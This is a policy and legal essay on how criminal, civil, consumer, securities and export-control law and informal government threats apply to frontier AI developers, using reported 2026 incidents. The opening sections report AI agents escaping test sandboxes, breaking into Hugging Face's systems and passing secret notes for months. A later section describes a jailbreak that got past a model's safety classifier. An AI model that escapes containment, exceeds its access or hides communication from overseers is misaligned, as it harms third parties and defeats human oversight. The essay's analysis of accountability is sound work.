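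Evidence of earlier warnings could make a prosecution more plausible. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, treats truly unexpected behaviour as the hardest case for prosecutors, but says courts might see it differently if a company had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. Two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

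Neither point establishes what anyone at OpenAI knew in July. Engineers who trace an incident back to May may have recognised the signs only afterwards, and California has yet to prove its allegations. Even if it does, a warning would be evidence of negligence if OpenAI missed it, or of recklessness if OpenAI ignored it. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if someone had realised that the models were inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue.

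Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet. Every laboratory now knows this can happen, so the next developer to make the mistake may find it harder to claim it was surprised. It would look more reckless, though its conduct might still not be a crime under this Act.

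### What civil law adds

Civil claims are easier to win than criminal charges because they often don't require intent, and the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The most likely claim after an intrusion like this one is negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. Each incident makes that easier to show. California has also passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, Alston & Bird report. A court can order a company to change its conduct as well as to pay damages. One suit over the intrusion seeks an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

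Consumer protection law lets officials act without waiting for a victim to sue. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight violated the state's consumer laws. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Justice Department has also served a subpoena. These laws mainly protect customers from deception and unfair treatment, whereas Hugging Face's complaint would be about a break-in, so the investigators may get further if OpenAI told its customers something untrue about its safety. None of these state officials takes orders from the president, so their investigations, like private lawsuits, support relying on existing law but not on a strong president.

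Securities law protects investors. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration documents, even if it made them innocently, and fraud rules also cover private sales. In 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had lied about how they used AI. As more AI companies go public, these rules will give them a reason to describe their risks honestly. But a company that warned investors its models might cause a catastrophe, and then caused one, could have complied fully with securities law.

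Courts used to doubt that software was a product, and therefore that the product liability law Vance relies on would cover it. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. Such claims suit cases where a chatbot harms its users, but they are a poor fit for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running an internal test and had not sold Hugging Face a product. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Laboratories use their strongest models internally first, so some of the most dangerous failures may happen before customers have a product to sue over.

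### Which harms the law reaches, and when

Existing criminal law works well against people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. Prosecutors can charge them before any damage occurs, because attempt and conspiracy are also crimes. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank is guilty of an attempt even if the agent fails.

The law usually addresses accidental harm by companies only after it happens. If people die, state prosecutors can charge manslaughter, which does not require intent to kill. In 2020, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its badly maintained power line. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no individual executives. An AI developer whose recklessness killed people could face similar charges, though prosecutors would have to show that the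 company's conduct, not just its model's, caused the deaths.

Prosecutors can also charge people who hide an incident. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. Prosecutors might find it easier to convict a developer of destroying its logs or lying to the FBI after an accident than of anything that led to the accident. But silence alone is often legal, as it would have been for OpenAI under SB 53, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

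The largest gap in existing law is dangerous conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. If a laboratory trains a model that it can't reliably control, and nothing goes wrong, it has probably committed no federal crime. Many states punish reckless endangerment, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the laboratory created a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and experts disagree about how large the risk is. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and raises the question of whether releasing a harmful system recklessly or negligently should be an offence.

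Congress has created offences of this kind for other industries. Under federal food law, a manager can be guilty without intending or knowing about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. The conviction did not require that the food had made anyone ill. A similar law for AI could punish executives who failed to keep a dangerous model contained, but Congress would have to pass it.

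## Whether threats change what companies do

Prosecutors would struggle to convict a developer whose model escaped against the developer's wishes, but officials can threaten companies they couldn't convict. A company may comply because fighting the government is expensive, or because it needs something else from the same officials.

### Wu's defence of threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that in some industries threats work better than rules. He was referring to warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency tells companies that it may act over something they are doing or planning. Most legal writers regard such threats as an abuse of power or a sign that the rulemaking process is broken.

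Wu reasoned that if an agency writes rules for a new technology, the rules will rest on poor information and probably last a long time, and lawsuits over them can prolong the uncertainty. If the agency waits, the industry may settle its habits and business models while nobody speaks for the public. A threat lets the agency state its concerns at once and drop them if they prove mistaken.

Wu limited the argument to industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are still unclear. Informal threats are much harder to justify in settled industries. He also thought agencies shouldn't use them to get around limits Congress has placed on their powers.

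One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. According to *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), the company promised to stop and paid $15,000 within a month. In another example, the FTC warned shops that it suspected some clothing sold as bamboo was rayon. Wu thought a warning letter could stop a practice even when the agency did not yet have the facts to bring a case.

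AI fits Wu's conditions at least as well as bamboo clothing does. The Super Intelligence Force did roughly what he recommended when it told AI companies to report rogue behaviour immediately.

### Brito's reply

Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, objected that threats let agencies avoid both public comment and court review. He cited the warning letters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a company sues over one, the FDA argues that the court should not hear the case because the agency has not yet made a final decision. The company can then comply or wait to see whether the agency acts on its threat.

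Wu had answered that a company is free to ignore a threat. Brito replied that agencies would have no reason to make threats if companies ignored them. He also thought Wu's argument from uncertainty applies to threats as well as rules, because an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. The official could investigate first, or use the emergency procedures Congress has provided for urgent rules.

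The Madison River case supports Brito on the law. The FCC later tried to hold Comcast, a much larger provider, to a policy based largely on Powell's speech, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the agency lacked the authority to do so. Madison River had probably paid to settle a case that the FCC could not have won. But the case also supports Wu's claim that threats can work quickly.

The FTC's bamboo letters are weaker evidence for Wu's argument than he supposed. He wrote that they led to formal action against manufacturers, but Brito points out that the FTC charged four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers in January 2010. The retailers had just seen the agency act, which probably made its letters more persuasive.

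Brito's example is Buckyballs, small, powerful magnets that people bought as desk toys and children sometimes swallowed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission asked shops to stop selling them before any judge had ruled, and the manufacturer went out of business. But the magnets were dangerous. After a court struck down the commission's later rule on such magnets in 2016 and they returned to the market, calls to American poison centres about swallowed magnets rose sharply. The commission may have both protected children and treated the company unfairly.

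*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) takes a middle position, concluding that an agency may begin with threats if it soon replaces them with law. Cortez found that the FDA relied on informal warnings about medical software for so long that they became outdated as computers changed. The FCC followed its early warnings about the internet with binding rules. Trump's opposition to AI legislation makes it harder to replace threats with law, although agencies could still write rules under their existing powers.

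### The arithmetic of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit crimes when they expect to gain more from doing so than from their other options. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the deterrent effect of a fine is its probability multiplied by its size.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model a month early, and officials threaten it with a $1 billion fine if it does. If the company thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of paying, the expected fine is $20 million and it releases the model early. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, the expected fine is $50 million and it waits. Officials could also raise the expected fine to $50 million by keeping the chance at 2 per cent and increasing the fine to $2.5 billion.

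Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. A president can make a threat sound more severe with a single post but can't easily make a conviction more likely.

A company may also fear costs that don't depend on a conviction. Suppose the chance of the $1 billion fine stays at 2 per cent, but the company sees a 30 per cent chance of an investigation that would cost it $100 million in legal fees and lost customers. That risk raises the expected cost by $30 million to $50 million, and the company waits. Most of the deterrence comes from the possible investigation, which prosecutors can open without persuading a judge that anyone broke the law.

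### Why vague standards make some companies too cautious and others too lax

In these examples the company knows which conduct will bring a fine. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a company chooses a level of risk, *x*. It gains B(*x*) and imposes an expected harm of L(*x*) on other people. A court later decides how much risk was acceptable, and F(*x*) is the probability that the company's choice will turn out to be too risky. If it does, the company pays for all the harm, so its expected profit is:

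B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*)

At the level of risk that is best for society, a small increase in risk changes the company's expected profit by:

[1 − F(*x*)]L′(*x*) − F′(*x*)L(*x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term makes the company lax, because it might escape liability and so bears only part of any extra harm. The second makes it cautious, because taking less risk raises its chance of paying nothing. The company takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is.

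In the following example, two companies face the same costs and the same vague instruction to test their models "responsibly". One expects officials to be strict, and the other expects them to be lenient. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm to others | Cost plus harm | Strict: chance of paying | Strict: company's expected cost | Lenient: chance of paying | Lenient: company's expected cost |
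|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 60 | 70 | 90% | 64 | 25% | 25 |
| Moderate | 20 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 40 | 20% | 28 |
| Heavy | 35 | 30 | 65 | 10% | 38 | 15% | 39.5 |

Moderate testing is best for society because it has the lowest combined cost and harm. If a clear rule required it, both companies would choose it, since they would spend $20 million and owe nothing more. Under the vague instruction, the company that expects strictness chooses heavy testing and the other chooses light testing.

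Under the executive approach, a company's guess about what officials will do may depend on how well it gets on with them. If so, companies that have quarrelled with the administration will tend to be too cautious, and companies with friends there will tend to be too lax, regardless of how risky their models are.

In *Legal Error*, a survey of this research, Schwartz (1998) reports that companies are usually too cautious unless opinions about the proper standard vary widely, as they do for AI. Calfee and Craswell also found that companies are most likely to take too little care when the proper standard requires cutting a risk almost to zero, which is what many people want for AI catastrophes, but that risk-averse companies will lean towards caution. Schwartz warns that there is little evidence of how large these effects are in practice.

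Approval in advance would spare a company some of the guesswork about the law. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty hurts companies when worse violations bring larger penalties or more enforcement, but can benefit them if they wait for a cautious regulator's approval before acting.

### Kennedy and US Steel, April 1962

*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) cites research which found that official pressure worked in industries including banking, breakfast cereals and Swedish textiles. These cases may not be typical, because much of the pressure is private and researchers may never hear of a threat that a company quietly obeyed or ignored. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 in the court record of a dispute over American officials' contacts with social media companies, and 67 of them were emails, calls or meetings.

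The steel dispute of 1962 happened largely in public. On 10 April US Steel announced price rises averaging $6 a ton, effective at midnight, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy*. The rise was about 3.5 per cent. JFK50's *US Steel Price Hike Poses Threat to Economic Stability* (2018) recounts that President John F. Kennedy had just persuaded the steelworkers' union to accept a modest contract to hold prices down, and felt the company had double-crossed him. Other large steelmakers soon announced the same increase.

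Kennedy had no legal power to set steel prices, and ten years earlier the Supreme Court had stopped Truman from seizing the mills. On 11 April 1962 he told reporters that the increases were "a wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest" (JFK Library, *News Conference 30, April 11, 1962*). The next day his brother Robert, the Attorney General, ordered a grand jury to investigate whether the companies had committed antitrust crimes, according to the newspaper report *Steel Price Rises* (Papers Past). *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (Alexander, 2017) reports that the Defense Department would order steel only from companies that reversed the increase.

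Investigators also played a part. Before dawn on 12 April, FBI agents began contacting reporters who had covered a Bethlehem Steel shareholders' meeting. They wanted to know whether Bethlehem's president had spoken against a price rise shortly before the company copied US Steel's, which might have been evidence of collusion. Robert Kennedy later recalled also sending agents to executives' offices and subpoenaing their records. Antitrust law gave prosecutors a legitimate reason to ask about identical price rises, but the early-morning calls alarmed many people who had no sympathy for the steel companies.

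On 13 April Inland Steel, a smaller rival, said it would not raise its prices. Bethlehem withdrew its increase that afternoon, and US Steel followed within hours. The companies had given way in three days, although nobody can say how much of this was due to the investigators. Inland's decision also put pressure on US Steel, which could not easily charge $6 a ton more than a competitor. Steel companies raised many of their prices a year later, and Kennedy did not fight them again.

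### China's technology companies, 2020–2025

China's government acted much more forcefully. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, a payments and lending company he controlled, was due to list its shares on 5 November and raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale ever. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

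In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. That July another regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had listed in New York. The same month, the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects.

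The campaign changed what companies did. Alibaba promised to end its exclusive deals, as the regulator had demanded. It also pledged 100 billion yuan to "common prosperity", the government's drive against inequality, although no law required it to. Calfee and Craswell's cautious company similarly offers more than officials have asked for, because it can't tell how much will satisfy them.

The Hang Seng Tech Index of large Chinese technology companies listed in Hong Kong lost about three-quarters of its value between February 2021 and October 2022, and Chinese technology companies lost well over $1 trillion in market value. The government's campaign was not the only cause, because China was also locking down cities against COVID-19 and interest rates were rising around the world. But investors evidently thought government policy mattered a great deal, because the index rose 22 per cent in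 a day on 16 March 2022, after Vice Premier Liu He promised to support markets and finish the campaign soon.

The government then slowly retreated. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan and said that the big platforms had fixed most of their problems. That month Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion before its failed listing. In February 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, met Ma and other entrepreneurs, and in April the legislature passed a law promising private companies fairer treatment. The government wanted the law to win back their confidence, though China's courts can do little to hold it to that promise.

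### Policy uncertainty and investment

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), by the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, tests more systematically whether unpredictable policy discourages investment. They used a computer to count articles in ten leading American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". A team read about 12,000 articles to check the counts.

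When Baker, Bloom and Davis's index of economic policy uncertainty rose, companies in industries that depended more on federal contracts tended to invest less than other companies, and their share prices became more volatile. For the whole economy, they estimated that an unexpected rise as large as the increase between 2005–06 and 2011–12 is usually followed by falls of about 6 per cent in investment, 1.1 per cent in industrial production and 0.35 per cent in employment.

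The comparison between industries makes it less likely that a weak economy explains all of the falls, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty caused them. The index also rises when Congress argues over a bill, so the study is evidence against unpredictable government of any kind, not just presidential discretion. A Congress that debated an AI law for five years without passing it could do similar harm.

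Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), found that policy uncertainty reduces investment more at companies whose investments are hard to reverse. Data centres are a good example. People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome less spending on data centres, but a company that is short of money or unsure of its future can cut safety research too.

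### From steel prices to AI models

The steel and Chinese episodes suggest that a government can quickly change what an AI company does if it makes a specific demand and controls something the company needs. Leading AI developers need export licences, federal contracts and permits for data centres. There are also few of them, so officials can reach most of them with half a dozen phone calls.

Kennedy could easily check whether US Steel had obeyed him by looking at its price list, and Chinese regulators could ask merchants whether Alibaba still demanded exclusivity. An official who tells a company to make its AI model safe can't check so easily. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but it relies on developers to give it access before release, and nobody yet has a test that can show a frontier model is safe.

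Threats, like the promises in the Accord, are therefore most likely to change what officials can see, such as a release date. A frightened company might contain its models better, or it might run fewer tests so it has fewer alarming results to explain. Officials would see fewer reports of trouble in either case.

Another difference is that competition pushed US Steel to back down, because it risked losing customers once Inland held its price. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to rivals that don't, so officials would have to press all the leading developers at once. US Steel could also cancel its price rise in an afternoon, but a developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. Officials would therefore have to make their threat before the release, when they know least about what the model can do.

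Much of the evidence Álvarez Ugarte surveys is about companies that changed their practices to avoid a new law. Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened legislation in this way in 2017, when she told social media companies to deal with the misuse of their platforms "or we will". Trump has largely given up this kind of threat by promising never to stifle AI.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared threats with inspection in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, but less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Inspectors of AI models would first have to work out what to measure, which pollution inspectors already know.

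## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models and threatened it with penalties. Within hours, the company had switched both models off for everyone. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The episode is the best evidence so far of how fast the government can act without an AI-specific statute and how much warning a company gets.

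### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and block any that look like hacking, including many that are probably harmless.

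Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The company also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it spend thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Trump had just invited developers to share models in this way in his order of 2 June.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak that got past one of the safeguards. Fable 5 pointed out flaws in some software and in one case showed how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

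Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

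Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for every customer but kept its other models online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

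### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June and then talked with them every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could supply the model to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under export control.

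Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Programmers pay for this with more refusals of harmless requests. Lutnick's letter of 30 June said he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW. Anthropic listed four commitments of its own:

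1. Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
2. The company will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will supply staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

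Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of the commitments expanded its existing work. Its post mentions no penalty for breaking the commitments, but one may not be needed, since Commerce could send another letter.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's first letter did not explain the threat. David Sacks publicly gave the administration's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. By his account, the danger was grave, the government used export controls reluctantly and as a last resort, and Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of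 safety.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, is responsible for such assessments.

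Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing important. On 12 June it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tried the same tasks on weaker models, including competitors' models, and reported that they found the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other people can use those models and could repeat the tests. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own experts thought better of Fable 5 than Sacks did, although strong safeguards can still have gaps.

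Both sides agree that someone got past a safeguard. On the first evening, officials may not have known whether the bypass would unlock one minor task or everything Mythos 5 could do, and they might reasonably have wanted the model offline while they found out. That reason weakens with each day of testing, and Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. It is also unclear whether Anthropic turned down an earlier request, since neither of its statements mentions one.

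Some people suspected the government was acting on a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. But two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, released its new GPT-5.6 model only to approved partners. That suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general, although they used a legal order against Anthropic and a request with OpenAI.

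### The powers Commerce cited

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that Kessler's bureau administers under the act. The bureau normally controls a product by adding it to a published list. An is-informed letter is quicker because it takes effect immediately, without public comment.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore found nothing new in the method, but it called the order's breadth unprecedented because the licence requirement applied to every foreign national in the world.

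Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision helps the government because it expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required" (GovInfo).

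But the provision covers only technology that the government has already identified under an earlier subsection of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. That subsection calls for a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and must include a public comment period. Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and needed none. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but section 4817(b)(1) supports this one only if the other departments had already helped identify models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June.

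The other ground is section 744.22, a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would want a model that is good at hacking, and Mayer Brown accept that the concern had a factual basis. It is harder to see why the order covered Canadians. Commerce could answer that a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere, so a ban on Russian users alone would be easy to evade. Even so, Mayer Brown know of no earlier case in which the bureau used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

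### Is using a model an export?

If an engineer shows controlled technical plans to a Chinese colleague in California, export regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Commerce applied the same idea to AI, treating a foreign national's use of Fable 5 in the United States as an export by Anthropic to that person's country.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. He considered three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

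- *The weights.* These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them. Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign employees, including some of the people it needed to fix the problem.
- *Dangerous answers.* The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking software is a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build such software might therefore count. To justify a ban on every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones.
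- *Any use of the model.* Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that using a model over the internet is an export at all.

He wrote on 15 June, when the letter was still secret. Bloomberg published it the next day, so the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could draw on its text. The letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers. To defend it, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a model "releases" the model's technology to that person.

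The essay calls this a considerable stretch. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in object code, the form a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

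Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But copying a model this way is laborious, much like recovering source code from object code, and the regulations don't treat that possibility as a release.

Other evidence favours the doubters. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export, and Mayer Brown point out that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to this kind of use. The House would have had little obvious reason to do so if the bureau already had the power.

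The essay adds that the regulations exempt software that a company has disseminated widely. This argument looks weaker, and it seems to conflict with the claim that Anthropic's customers never receive the model.

Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay disagree less than the terms "plausible" and "a considerable stretch" suggest. Both accept that Commerce can probably keep foreign employees away from a model's weights, and both doubt that ordinary use is an export. The order's legal support was therefore weakest for its largest effect, which was on the public.

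### Why no judge ruled on it

A company that thinks a federal agency has exceeded its powers normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Congress ruled out such suits for most export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts officials' actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and court review.

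In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit described these export decisions as "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had sued over new rules for computer files that people can use to print guns. The court reasoned that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, that the government gives that consent mainly through the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the Act does not apply to these decisions. One of the three judges dissented, though mostly about a State Department rule under a different law.

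The ruling does not bind courts in Washington, DC. Even where it is binding, a company can probably still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside their statute. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court likened the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. If the government relies on classified evidence, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) lets it show that evidence to the judge but not the company.

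A company could also disobey the order and defend itself afterwards, because officials must hold a hearing before they impose a civil penalty under the export law. But this is dangerous for executives, who risk up to 20 years in prison if they willfully break that law.

Anthropic did not sue. A few weeks earlier, it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long fight with the government might have frightened investors. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that negotiation may work faster than litigation in such cases.

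On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, saying the shutdown threatened its existence. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

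Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because no court ruled on that question, the government can make the same legal claim in another letter, and it could again avoid a ruling by withdrawing the letter within a few weeks.

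### Accountability for the order

Anthropic could not have known the standard beforehand. Commerce had said in published opinions that remote use was not an export, and nobody had said how serious a jailbreak must be before the government would act. Developers have no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity either. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Commerce could also set a threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that worry it in a temporary category of its control list.

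The order is clearer about who made the decision and under what authority, since Lutnick signed the letter and cited the provisions he relied on. But he gave no findings of fact, so nobody could check whether those provisions applied to the case.

Anthropic had little chance to contest the decision. If Sacks is right, it heard from officials before the letter arrived, but it had no formal hearing. Commerce's rules let a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, which would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his own boss. In practice the company bargained, and this worked. But a bargain depends on what each side needs from the other. Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government research, which had little to do with one jailbreak, though it may have been willing to offer this anyway.

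The public found out about the order because Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening and Bloomberg later obtained the letter. Hundreds of millions of people would have noticed Fable 5 disappear anyway, but a letter about a model with a dozen corporate customers might have stayed secret. Just Security urged Commerce to issue public guidance on the threat and on what would end the restrictions.

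### What the speed was worth

The case for discretion is that the government acted three days after the launch, when no AI-specific statute let any American official halt a release. California's SB 53 provides for fines but not recalls, and the European Commission could not yet use its powers over general-purpose models. If the danger was as serious as Sacks believed, a legislature that started work on 9 June would have been far too late to stop someone from, for example, attacking a hospital with Fable 5's help.

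Officials could also adjust the order as they learned more. They first restored access for organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, waited for the new classifier and then lifted the controls, all without a vote or a new rule.

The order may not have prevented any harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from a competitor's model that evening. In that case, the order's main benefit was a better classifier, which Anthropic might have built anyway.

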